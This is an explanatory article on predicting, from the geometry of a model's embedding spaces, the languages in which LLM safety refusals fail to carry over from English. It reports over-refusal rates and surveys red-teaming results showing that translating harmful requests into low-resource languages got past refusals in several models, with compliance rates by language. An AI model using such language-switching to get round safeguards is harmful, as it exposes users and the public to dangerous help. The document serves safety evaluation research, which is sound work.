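# Predicting where safety behaviour fails to transfer from embedding space geometry

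## Why refusals learned in English may not reach other languages

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then train them further to decline requests for dangerous or illegal help. Most of the examples in this safety training are in English, and the refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. A model that declines a request in English may answer the same request in Latvian or Yoruba. Safety transfer is the carrying over of refusals from one language or subject to another.

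One way to find failures of safety transfer is to give a model harmful requests in each language and read its answers. This takes translators, native speakers and a lot of time, and has to be repeated for every new model. It may be possible to predict where refusals will be missing with less work, using the geometry of the model's representations. A model represents words and sentences as lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space, and the pattern of these points differs between languages.

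### Safety training and its data

In one common method, developers collect pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one a refusal and the other a harmful reply, and train the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built more than 4,000 such pairs in each of twelve European languages. Such collections are rare, and the researchers cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only.

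*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives practical reasons for the shortage. Native speakers willing to write harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation converts the words of an English request but doesn't add the local groups, events and slurs that make a request harmful in another country. Well-trained models also often refuse to translate harmful requests.

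Datasets that list a language may still lack material on some topics in that language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found nothing originally written in Hausa or Swahili on self-harm or sexual content.

### Low-resource languages, distance and script

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Because developers seldom publish their training data, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. The paper's low-resource group is Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

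Other studies define low-resource languages differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues classify Polish as low-resource, while Aziz and colleagues classify it as high-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) criticises an earlier study of 14 languages, which reported that refusals have much the same internal basis everywhere, for including only one truly low-resource language, Yoruba. A claim about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off. A leading developer's routine tests may not cover low-resource languages at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports harmful-request tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, all high- or medium-resource on the Common Crawl measure, and pools the seven into a single rate.

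Language distance is how much two languages differ in descent, grammar or vocabulary. Spanish and Portuguese are close on all three, while English and Yoruba are far apart. Script, or writing system, is separate from language distance. Tajik is closely related to Iranian Persian but is written mostly in Cyrillic. Script affects a model because the model first cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and it tends to cut words in rarely seen scripts into many fragments that carry little meaning by themselves. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that uneven training coverage was the most often cited cause of weak safety transfer, with script, fragmented tokens and word structure contributing.

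### How researchers count refusals

In the usual test, researchers translate a list of harmful English requests, ideally have native speakers check the translations, and put each request to the model. A second language model, the judge, labels every answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share it answers. A careful test also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never complied with harmful requests, but it also refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests worded almost identically to the harmful ones.

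Judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge's labels and found 92.5% agreement. Agreement was lower in some languages in a ten-language joint test by government AI safety institutes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that judge and human disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge marked an answer as safe when it opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content.

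A model may also neither refuse a harmful request nor comply with it. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that in ten African languages, models often failed to help with harmful requests only because the language in their answers was too poor to be useful. A low compliance rate in such a language may reflect incompetence, and that protection would presumably disappear as the model got better at the language.

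### How large the gap is

In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to several leading open models in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of them in English and with 13.7% on average in translation. Not every model showed this gap. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% throughout, and Llama-3.3-70B complied most often in English, at 13.0% compared with 5.3% in translation.

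Averages over many languages also hide the worst cases. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.6% of harmful requests in English, 2.3% in Polish and 34.6% in Latvian. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3.3% in English and 5.6% in Latvian. Aziz and colleagues report that the refusal rate for three small open models falls from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

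The strongest models have mostly closed the safety gap between English and the other languages tested. In 2023 Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages, against less than 15% for high-resource ones, as Lemofouet and colleagues recount. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark from July, gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect safety score both in English alone and across a set of four languages that includes English. The twelve models below a perfect score dropped by an average of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, between English and the four-language set. English prompts make up a quarter of that set, so the average drop for the other three languages is about 0.04. Smaller open models still give more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that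 Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper attributes the fall from 79% to 9.3% to two more years of multilingual safety training, which is plausible, though the two figures come from different models.

Models sometimes produce less harmful content in another language than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested requests about weapons, terrorism and crime in English and Korean, and found less harmful content in the Korean answers. When the trick wording meant to get round a model's refusals was removed, Korean answers from closed models still contained slightly less harmful content than English ones, but those from open models contained more.

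Refusals also vary with the subject of the request. In the institutes' joint test of two older open models, defences against trick wording were weakest, especially outside English, and refusals to help with copyright violations were among the strongest. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. For one model, the gap between English and the best language was about 14 percentage points.

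So the gap depends on the language, the subject and the model. The difference between Olmo and Qwen3.5 is a reason to look inside the model, because a ranking of languages by how much text they have is the same for both and so cannot explain it.

### Vectors, layers and maps

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word or a text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a program trained on a lot of English text gives "dog" the vector (3, 4), "cat" the vector (4, 3) and "tax" the vector (4, −3). "Dog" and "cat" lie close together because people use them in similar sentences.

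Cosine similarity measures this closeness by the angle between two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. All three vectors here have length 5, so the similarity of "dog" and "cat" is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, while that of "dog" and "tax" is (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0.

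A linear map computes each number in a new vector as a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. For example, the linear map that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) rotates every vector by a quarter turn. Suppose a second program, trained only on Spanish text, puts "perro" (dog) at (−4, 3) and "gato" (cat) at (−3, 4). These coordinates differ from the English ones, but the quarter turn carries "dog" at (3, 4) and "cat" at (4, 3) exactly onto "perro" and "gato". Two spaces are near-isomorphic, meaning they have nearly the same internal shape, when a simple linear map carries one whole space almost onto the other in this way.

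A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. "Bank" enters the model with the same vector in "she sat on the river bank" and "she paid the money into the bank", but a few layers up its hidden states differ, because the layers have mixed in information from the words before it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers who want one vector for a whole request often use the hidden state of its last token, because it can draw on the entire request.

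Two statistics recur in this research. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. For example, if two harmful prompts score 2 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 3, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

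AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every Yoruba score were ten points lower, the AUC for Yoruba would stay the same, but a model that refuses only above some fixed score would stop refusing.

### The argument in four premises

The case for predicting safety failures from geometry runs as follows.

1. The geometry of a language's representations depends in known ways on its distance from other languages, the amount of text available for it, its script and the domain, or subject matter, of that text.
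2. What researchers learned about this from embedding spaces trained separately, one for each language, also holds for the languages inside a single model.
3. Where a language's general geometry is poor, in the sense that it matches that of English badly, the model also represents harm poorly in that language.
4. Where the model represents harm poorly, refusals are missing.

If all four hold, a developer could measure the geometry with harmless sentences and learn which languages and subjects are poorly protected before anyone observes a failure.

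Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The supposed causes of poor geometry tend to occur together. Four of the six low-resource languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues have non-Latin scripts, and all six are far from English, so researchers may attribute the effect of one cause to another. Separately trained spaces also differ from a multilingual model, which uses the same parameters for every language. Sharing parameters may bring translations closer together or leave too little capacity for small languages, and neither can happen when the spaces are trained separately. A model may also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even where the general match between languages is poor. The difference between a recipe for soup and a recipe for explosives may be coarse enough to remain detectable, while a local euphemism may go undetected even where the match is good.

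The step from representing harm to refusing is the most disputed. Aziz and colleagues found that in many cases where the model did not refuse, its hidden states in low-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The findings of Azime and colleagues suggest an opposite failure, in which a model that performs poorly in a language may give no usable help even when it does not refuse.

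Even if each link holds as a tendency, the whole chain may not. Suppose geometry correlates at 0.7 with how well a model represents harm, and how well it represents harm correlates at 0.7 with refusals. The correlation between geometry and refusals could still be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so researchers have to measure it directly.

The prediction could also succeed even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A shortage of text in a language might degrade both its geometry and its refusals, with neither affecting the other. Geometry would then predict failures correctly, but for any single model, the language's share of Common Crawl might predict them just as well.

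## What it means for two embedding spaces to have the same shape

To claim that a language's geometry matches that of English poorly, researchers need to measure the match. Most of their measures come from work between 2013 and 2020 on word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed vector and were learned separately for each language. Chat assistants don't represent words this way, so the results below are of historical interest. But researchers still use many of the same formulas, which have the same weaknesses.

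### Translating with a linear map

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text. They plotted the vectors for a few numbers and animals in English and Spanish, rotated the plots by hand, and found that the points formed similar arrangements. They reasoned that this happens because all languages describe the same world, in which, for example, a cat is smaller than a dog. They therefore looked for a single linear map from the English vectors to the Spanish ones.

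They took the 5,000 most frequent words in the source language, got translations from Google Translate, and searched for the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and zᵢ is the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and looked up the word in the other language with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Researchers call this task dictionary induction, and its accuracy is the share of test words for which the top match is a correct translation. On the next 1,000 words accuracy was 33% from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Matching words by their spelling gave 13% and 5%. With several billion words of training text, English–Spanish accuracy rose to 53%.

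Mikolov and colleagues also used geometry to predict which words would be mistranslated. If the mapped vector of an English word lands far from every Spanish word vector, the translation is probably wrong. Keeping only words whose best match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 left 54% of the test words, but accuracy on those was 71%.

### Rotations and the Procrustes problem

An unrestricted linear map can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, argued that the map should only rotate or reflect. They compared the problem to two cartographers who each draw England without a compass. The drawings differ only in angle, so turning one until the cities line up is enough to match them.

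Suppose a matrix W maps English word vectors to Italian ones. Similarity scores computed in the two directions agree only if the transpose Wᵀ maps Italian vectors back to English. A word mapped to Italian and back should return to where it started, so WᵀWx = x for every x. Therefore WᵀW = I, the identity matrix, which makes W orthogonal. As *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) points out, orthogonal maps preserve lengths and angles. Every word therefore keeps the same neighbours. This argument shows what the map must look like if the two spaces match, but it doesn't show that they match.

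Finding the best orthogonal map is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, after the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or cut his victims to fit a bed. Put the vectors of n English words in the columns of a matrix X and those of their translations, in the same order, in the columns of Y. The problem is to

minimise ‖WX − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches along perpendicular axes. The stretch factors are the singular values. If UΣVᵀ is the decomposition of YXᵀ, the best map is W = UVᵀ.

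The proof starts by expanding the squared error. Because W preserves lengths, only one term depends on W, and the error is smallest when the trace of WXYᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is largest. Since XYᵀ = VΣUᵀ, that trace equals the trace of (UᵀWV)Σ, which is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of UᵀWV. This matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when UᵀWV = I, which gives W = UVᵀ.

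We can check this with the earlier example, where "dog" is at (3, 4), "cat" at (4, 3), "perro" at (−4, 3) and "gato" at (−3, 4). YXᵀ has rows (−24, −25) and (25, 24) and singular values 49 and 1. UVᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the same quarter turn as before.

Allowing only rotations and reflections also protects against bad data. Smith and colleagues made a crude dictionary from words spelled identically in English and Italian, such as "London" and "DNA". Trained on this dictionary, the unrestricted map from 2013 translated 1% of English test words correctly, while their method translated 40%. *Edeflip* (2025) still used Procrustes, with a human-made dictionary, to translate between English and Yoruba.

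*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) used no bilingual dictionary. It trained W against a classifier that learned to distinguish mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones. Once the classifier could no longer tell them apart, the highest-confidence matches served as a dictionary for Procrustes. A method like this uses only the shapes of the two spaces, so it should fail when the shapes differ.

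### Near-isomorphism and related ideas

For translation, two embedding spaces are exactly isomorphic if a single orthogonal matrix maps every word's vector to the vector of its translation. They are near-isomorphic if the best orthogonal matrix W leaves an error, ‖WX − Y‖², that is small compared with ‖Y‖², where the columns of X are the word vectors and the columns of Y are the vectors of their translations. There is no agreed cut-off for "small". Some papers use a looser standard that allows any linear map, but a good fit then means little unless there are many more words than dimensions. With 300-dimensional vectors, an unrestricted linear map can fit almost any 300 word pairs perfectly, even if all the translations are wrong.

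An isometry is a map that preserves all distances. Orthogonal maps are isometries, and so are shifts of the whole space. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the average vector from each space. This leaves no shift to correct, so any isometry between the centred spaces is orthogonal.

Graph isomorphism concerns links and ignores distances. In a nearest-neighbour graph, each word is a dot linked to the dot of its nearest neighbour. Two such graphs are isomorphic if their dots can be paired up so that the links correspond exactly. They are isospectral if they have the same eigenvalues, a list of numbers computed from the links. If no word has tied nearest neighbours, exactly isomorphic spaces have isomorphic graphs. Isomorphic graphs are always isospectral. Neither statement holds in reverse.

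Near-isomorphic spaces can have non-isomorphic nearest-neighbour graphs. Suppose "dog" lies 0.50 from "cat" and 0.51 from "wolf". A tiny shift can make "wolf" the nearest neighbour, and the graphs no longer match. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) drew ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and the graphs were isomorphic in only one. They concluded that word embeddings are not even approximately isomorphic across languages. The test can't support that conclusion, because in the same paper an orthogonal map translated English words into Spanish with 82% accuracy.

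### Eigenvector similarity

Since exact graph isomorphism was too strict, Søgaard and colleagues introduced a graded measure. For each language they build the nearest-neighbour graph and its adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two words are linked. D is a diagonal matrix holding each word's number of links, and L = D − A is the graph's Laplacian. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Lv = λv. Together the eigenvalues describe how the graph as a whole hangs together. The measure is

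Δ = Σ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)², summed over the k largest eigenvalues

where k is the smallest number of eigenvalues that make up more than 90% of the total in at least one of the two graphs. In spite of its name, eigenvector similarity compares eigenvalues, and a higher value means the graphs are less alike.

For example, four words might form a chain in one language, with eigenvalues 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0. In the other language, three of the words have the fourth as their nearest neighbour, which makes a star with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0. The chain's two largest eigenvalues make up 90.2% of its total, so k is 2 and Δ = (3.41 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² ≈ 1.34.

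A Δ of zero doesn't establish that two graphs are isomorphic. Boulet (2009) gives a pair of non-isomorphic graphs with the same Laplacian eigenvalues. For graphs of up to 11 nodes, John D. Cook's *can you hear the shape of a network* (2016) estimates a very roughly 90% chance that two graphs with the same Laplacian eigenvalues are isomorphic. Much less is known about large graphs. *Almost all graphs have no cospectral mates with height relative small to* (2026) reports a proof that the largest connected part of a random sparse graph almost surely shares its adjacency eigenvalues with some non-isomorphic graph. Nearest-neighbour graphs are sparse but not random, so the result may not apply to them.

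A bigger problem in practice is that the eigenvalues don't depend on which word has which vector. If someone shuffled the vectors among the Spanish words, so that "perro" took the vector of "impuesto" (tax), Δ would stay the same, even though no linear map could then translate between the two languages.

### Gromov–Hausdorff distance

Patra and colleagues compare distances directly. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of points is found by measuring how far each point is from the nearest point of the other set and taking the largest result:

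H(X, Y) = max { max over x of min over y of d(x, y), max over y of min over x of d(x, y) }

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest value H can take when isometries f and g move the two sets around:

GH(X, Y) = min over f, g of H(f(X), g(Y))

Suppose one set consists of the points 0 and 1 on a line, and the other of 0 and 3. The Hausdorff distance is 2, because the point 3 is 2 away from 1, the nearest point in the other set. Shifting the second set left by 1 gives −1 and 2. Every point is now 1 away from the nearest point in the other set, and no other position gives a smaller Hausdorff distance, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is 1.

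The result depends on the worst-placed point, so a few odd words can make two otherwise similar spaces look far apart. The measure also ignores translations, as eigenvector similarity does. Computing it exactly is infeasible for real vocabularies, so Patra and colleagues estimate a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. A small lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true distance is small.

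The two measures sometimes rank language pairs very differently. Among the ten pairs that Patra and colleagues tested, Russian and Ukrainian had the second-smallest Gromov–Hausdorff distance (0.18), and English and Korean had the largest (0.92). By eigenvector similarity, Russian and Ukrainian were the least alike, with a score of 16.4 against 6.6 for English and Korean. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related, so eigenvector similarity is surely the measure that is wrong here.

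### Relational similarity

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, use a simpler measure that does take translations into account. They start from a list of translation pairs, compute the cosine similarity between every two words on the list in one language, do the same for their translations, and correlate the two sets of similarities. The correlation is 1 if the spaces are perfectly isomorphic.

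Suppose the English similarities are 0.8 for "doctor" and "nurse", 0.2 for "doctor" and "river", and 0.1 for "nurse" and "river". If the corresponding Spanish similarities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation between the two sets is about 0.98. If the Spanish similarities are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the correlation is about −0.71, because the Spanish word for "nurse" is now close to the word for "river" and far from the word for "doctor".

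Each similarity between two words has to be paired with the similarity between their translations. The paper describes correlating "sorted lists" of similarities, but sorting each list separately would turn the second Spanish example into 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation would then be 1 even though the two spaces differ in which words are related.

Relational similarity requires a dictionary, which may be hard to get for a low-resource language. It is also unaffected by the overall scale of the similarities. For example, Spanish values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 are half the English ones and give a correlation of 1. But the angles between the words differ between the two languages, so no orthogonal map could make the two spaces coincide.

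### Measures based on singular values

*The Secret is in the Spectra* (Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) uses the singular values of each language's matrix of word vectors, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. These describe how far the words spread along each of d perpendicular directions. When the condition number, σ₁/σ_d, is large, small errors in the vectors can produce large errors in a map learned from them.

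The smallest singular values may be mostly noise, so the researchers first estimate how many directions matter. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), rounded down

The effective rank is d if all the singular values are equal, and it falls as a few directions come to dominate. The effective condition number is σ₁ divided by the singular value whose position equals the effective rank. With singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 0.1, the formula gives 3.03, so the effective rank is 3. The ordinary condition number is 4/0.1 = 40, while the effective condition number is 4/2 = 2.

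Dubossarsky and colleagues score a language pair by taking the harmonic mean of the two effective condition numbers, 2κ₁κ₂/(κ₁ + κ₂). The score indicates how well conditioned the two spaces are, rather than how similar they are. Two identical spaces with an effective condition number of 40 score 40, while two very different spaces that each have a value of 2 score 2. A poorly conditioned space may be hard to map onto any other space.

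Their other measure, the singular value gap, does compare the two spaces. It is the sum of (log σᵢ¹ − log σᵢ²)² over all positions i, and is zero when the two lists of singular values are identical. Shuffling the words doesn't change it, which is also true of eigenvector similarity.

### A forecast from eight language pairs

Søgaard and colleagues used eigenvector similarity to predict where transfer between languages would fail. They ran the dictionary-free method of 2017 on eight language pairs and compared its accuracy with Δ. They also ran Procrustes on a dictionary of identically spelled words.

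| Language pair | Accuracy, no dictionary | Accuracy, identical words | Eigenvector similarity (higher = less alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89% | 82.62% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83% | 52.63% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71% | 39.22% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06% | 46.56% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62% | 24.35% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07% | 42.96% | 5.01 |
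| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.45% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.01% | 7.33 |

The correlation between Δ and the accuracy of the dictionary-free method is about −0.89, so a higher Δ goes with lower accuracy. The paper's abstract calls this "near-perfect", but eight pairs are too few to confirm that. Ronald Fisher's standard approximation converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n observations. Ignoring the sign of the correlation, z is 1.42 and the standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.55 to 2.30. This corresponds to a correlation between about 0.50 and 0.98, which means geometry could account for anywhere from a quarter of the variation in accuracy to nearly all of it.

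Even this interval is probably too narrow. Seven of the eight pairs include English, so they aren't independent, and three accuracies are practically zero. These near-zero accuracies are also partly due to chance. With different random starting points, the method did about as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish in roughly one run out of ten. Each Δ in the table comes from only ten graphs of ten words each.

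The last two columns of numbers show a weaker correlation. With identically spelled words as a dictionary, accuracy for the three failed pairs rises to between 28% and 43%, and the correlation with Δ drops to about 0.69, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.94. A little information about translations made up for a good deal of the mismatch in shape, so much of the original correlation reflects how fragile one method was.

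Patra and colleagues tried the same forecast on other languages. Across the nine pairs with reported accuracies, the dictionary-free method's accuracy correlated at 0.61 with eigenvector similarity, even at the vocabulary size that worked best for that measure, and at 0.87 with the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. But with only nine pairs, the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely.

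### Forecasts from hundreds of language pairs

Dubossarsky and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to compute all the geometric measures except relational similarity, and added distances between languages from a linguistic database. They compared these scores with results on dictionary induction, machine translation into English, parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) and tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table gives the sizes of the correlations. Its first column is for the largest of their three dictionary collections and a Procrustes method trained on a dictionary.

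| Predictor | Dictionary induction (420 pairs) | Translation (54 pairs) | Parsing (930 pairs) | Tagging (840 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value gap | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Effective condition number | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Eigenvector similarity | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Distance in grammar | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
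| Best combination | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

For dictionary induction without a seed dictionary, the setting closest to the 2018 test, eigenvector similarity correlated at 0.49, which is at the very bottom of the interval computed from the eight pairs.

The measures based on singular values did best overall, although for dictionary induction Dubossarsky and colleagues used only the first 40 singular values in the gap because this worked slightly better. The full set also beat the older measures. The 420 pairs contain less information than 420 independent pairs would, since each pair appears once in each direction with the same geometric score, leaving only 210 distinct values. The pairs also come from two groups of 15 languages, one made up entirely of related European languages and the other far more varied. This difference between the groups could by itself produce part of the correlation.

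The geometric measures also missed information that linguists' databases contain. Adding distances between languages in descent, grammar and location to these measures raised the correlation for dictionary induction from 0.79 to 0.91. In machine translation, grammatical distance alone outperformed every geometric measure.

The systems in the other three tasks didn't use the vectors whose geometry the researchers had measured. Dubossarsky and colleagues take this as a sign that their measures capture something deep about the languages. It could equally mean that the measures are a proxy for how much text a language has.

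The most worrying result for finding weak spots in advance came from low-resource languages. In the tagging data, where all the target languages were low-resource, the researchers tested how well geometry could pick out the best source language for each target. The measures based on singular values had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.10 in absolute value. The researchers suspect that transfer to these languages tends to fail whatever the source language, so there is little difference between sources to predict.

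### What changes the scores

Vulić and colleagues warn that absolute isomorphism scores for different language pairs "are not directly comparable", and they follow changes within each pair instead. Their warning casts doubt on the correlations above, which all compare scores between pairs. Such a correlation can still be real even if the scores are only roughly comparable, but there is no justification for a fixed danger level, such as a Gromov–Hausdorff distance of 0.4.

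Routine preparation of the vectors also changes the scores. Vulić and colleagues found a much larger Gromov–Hausdorff distance between English and Spanish spaces when they neither scaled the vectors to the same length nor subtracted the average vector. Subtracting the average slightly improved relational similarity but slightly increased the Gromov–Hausdorff distance later in training. Relational similarity also kept rising after translation accuracy levelled off, so a better score doesn't always mean better transfer.

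The choice of training algorithm can matter more than the language. When Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm from the English ones, the accuracy of the dictionary-free method fell from 82% to zero. The Spanish vectors from the two algorithms did about equally well on a test of word similarity within Spanish, so their quality doesn't explain the drop.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into scores for each possible next token. Models with a higher effective rank tended to predict text better, with many exceptions. Effective rank differed by a factor of two among models of one size with nearly the same prediction error, and by a factor of eight among the smallest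 models. Larger training batches raised effective rank without reliably improving performance. The researchers conclude that such geometric measures mainly reflect training choices, and that people should compare them only between models trained in matching ways.

Their models had at most 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings), and they studied each model as a whole rather than its languages, so the finding doesn't directly refute the forecasts of Dubossarsky and colleagues. It matters more for comparing different models than for comparing two languages inside one model, since those languages went through the same training run. For example, it complicates explaining why Olmo-3.1-32B complied with far more translated requests than Qwen3.5-27B did. Different developers trained those two models in different ways, so a difference in their geometry could come from training settings that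 have nothing to do with safety.

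## Language distance, data size and script as causes of divergence

Distance from English, a shortage of text and an unfamiliar script often occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects on geometry by comparing many languages. The most useful experiments change one property and keep the others fixed, for example by removing most of the Spanish text before training.

### Language distance

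Early researchers mostly attributed divergence to language distance. The dictionary-free method of 2017 had worked in its inventors' tests on languages such as Spanish, German, Russian and Chinese. Søgaard and colleagues suspected that it would do worse on agglutinative languages, which build long words out of many parts. In Finnish, for example, "taloissani" means "in my houses". One English noun can correspond to dozens of Finnish forms, each with its own vector.

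The results fitted this suspicion. The method worked well for English–Spanish but failed for English–Estonian and English–Finnish. It had some success between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, so the vectors for these two languages were good enough to match each other.

The Finnish vectors came from only 12 million words of Wikipedia, compared with 363 million for Spanish. To rule out a shortage of text, the researchers tried again with 1.7 billion words of Finnish web pages, and accuracy stayed at zero. A mismatch in sources may explain the second result, because the English vectors apparently still came from Wikipedia, and the same paper reports that even English–Spanish accuracy falls close to zero when the two languages' texts come from different kinds of source. A separate experiment, which cut every corpus to 1.1 million sentences, gives a better comparison. With Wikipedia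 text, English–Spanish accuracy was still 46.5%, while Finnish and Hungarian did poorly whatever the source.

Patra and colleagues also concluded that embedding spaces become less alike as languages become more distantly related. Their estimates of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance from English were 0.17 for French, 0.20 for Spanish, 0.34 for Ukrainian, 0.44 for Russian and 0.50 for Hindi, with Korean by far the furthest away.

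Swedish is a Germanic language like English, but the distance between their embedding spaces was 0.46, greater than the distance from English to Ukrainian or Russian. The training text may explain this. Patra and colleagues used vectors trained on Wikipedia, and Vulić and colleagues point out that a bot generated most of the articles in the Swedish edition.

### Data size and training

Vulić and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the divergence researchers had attributed to language distance was due to too little text and training. They started from a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of translating English words into that language. Small Wikipedias often belong to distant languages, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. They therefore simulated low-resource languages by reducing the amount of text used for high-resource ones.

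In one study, researchers trained Spanish vectors on random samples of the Spanish Wikipedia, from 10,000 to 15 million sentences, and mapped each set to English vectors trained on the full English Wikipedia. The sample of 50,000 sentences contained 1.3 million words, about as many as the Wikipedias of Amharic, Yoruba and Khmer. Accuracy and isomorphism both improved with more text. Accuracy on common words levelled off at one to two million sentences, but accuracy on rarer words kept improving up to about ten million. Arabic and Japanese followed a similar pattern.

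Stopping training early had a similar effect to removing text. Researchers usually train on every language for the same number of passes through its text, so a language with little text gets far fewer updates and may be under-trained as well as short of data.

The most convincing experiment showed that linguistic distance is not the only cause of divergence by mapping English to English, where the distance is zero. The mapping still needed one million sentences to match all the common test words to themselves and five million to match the rarer ones. Most low-resource Wikipedias are smaller than that. A likely reason is that training starts each word at a random position and moves it slightly whenever the word occurs. The final position of a word that occurs only six times depends heavily on chance and on those six sentences.

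Vulić and colleagues then compared real languages under increasingly similar conditions. They paired Bengali with Tamil, and Spanish with Basque, Quechua and Galician, whose speakers live in regions with related cultures. First they matched the number of words. Next they used only articles that exist in both Wikipedias, to match the topics. Finally they replaced each word with its dictionary form, such as "house" for "houses", to remove most differences in word endings.

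The table shows how well each language aligned with English. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a method that always ranks the right word second scores 0.5.
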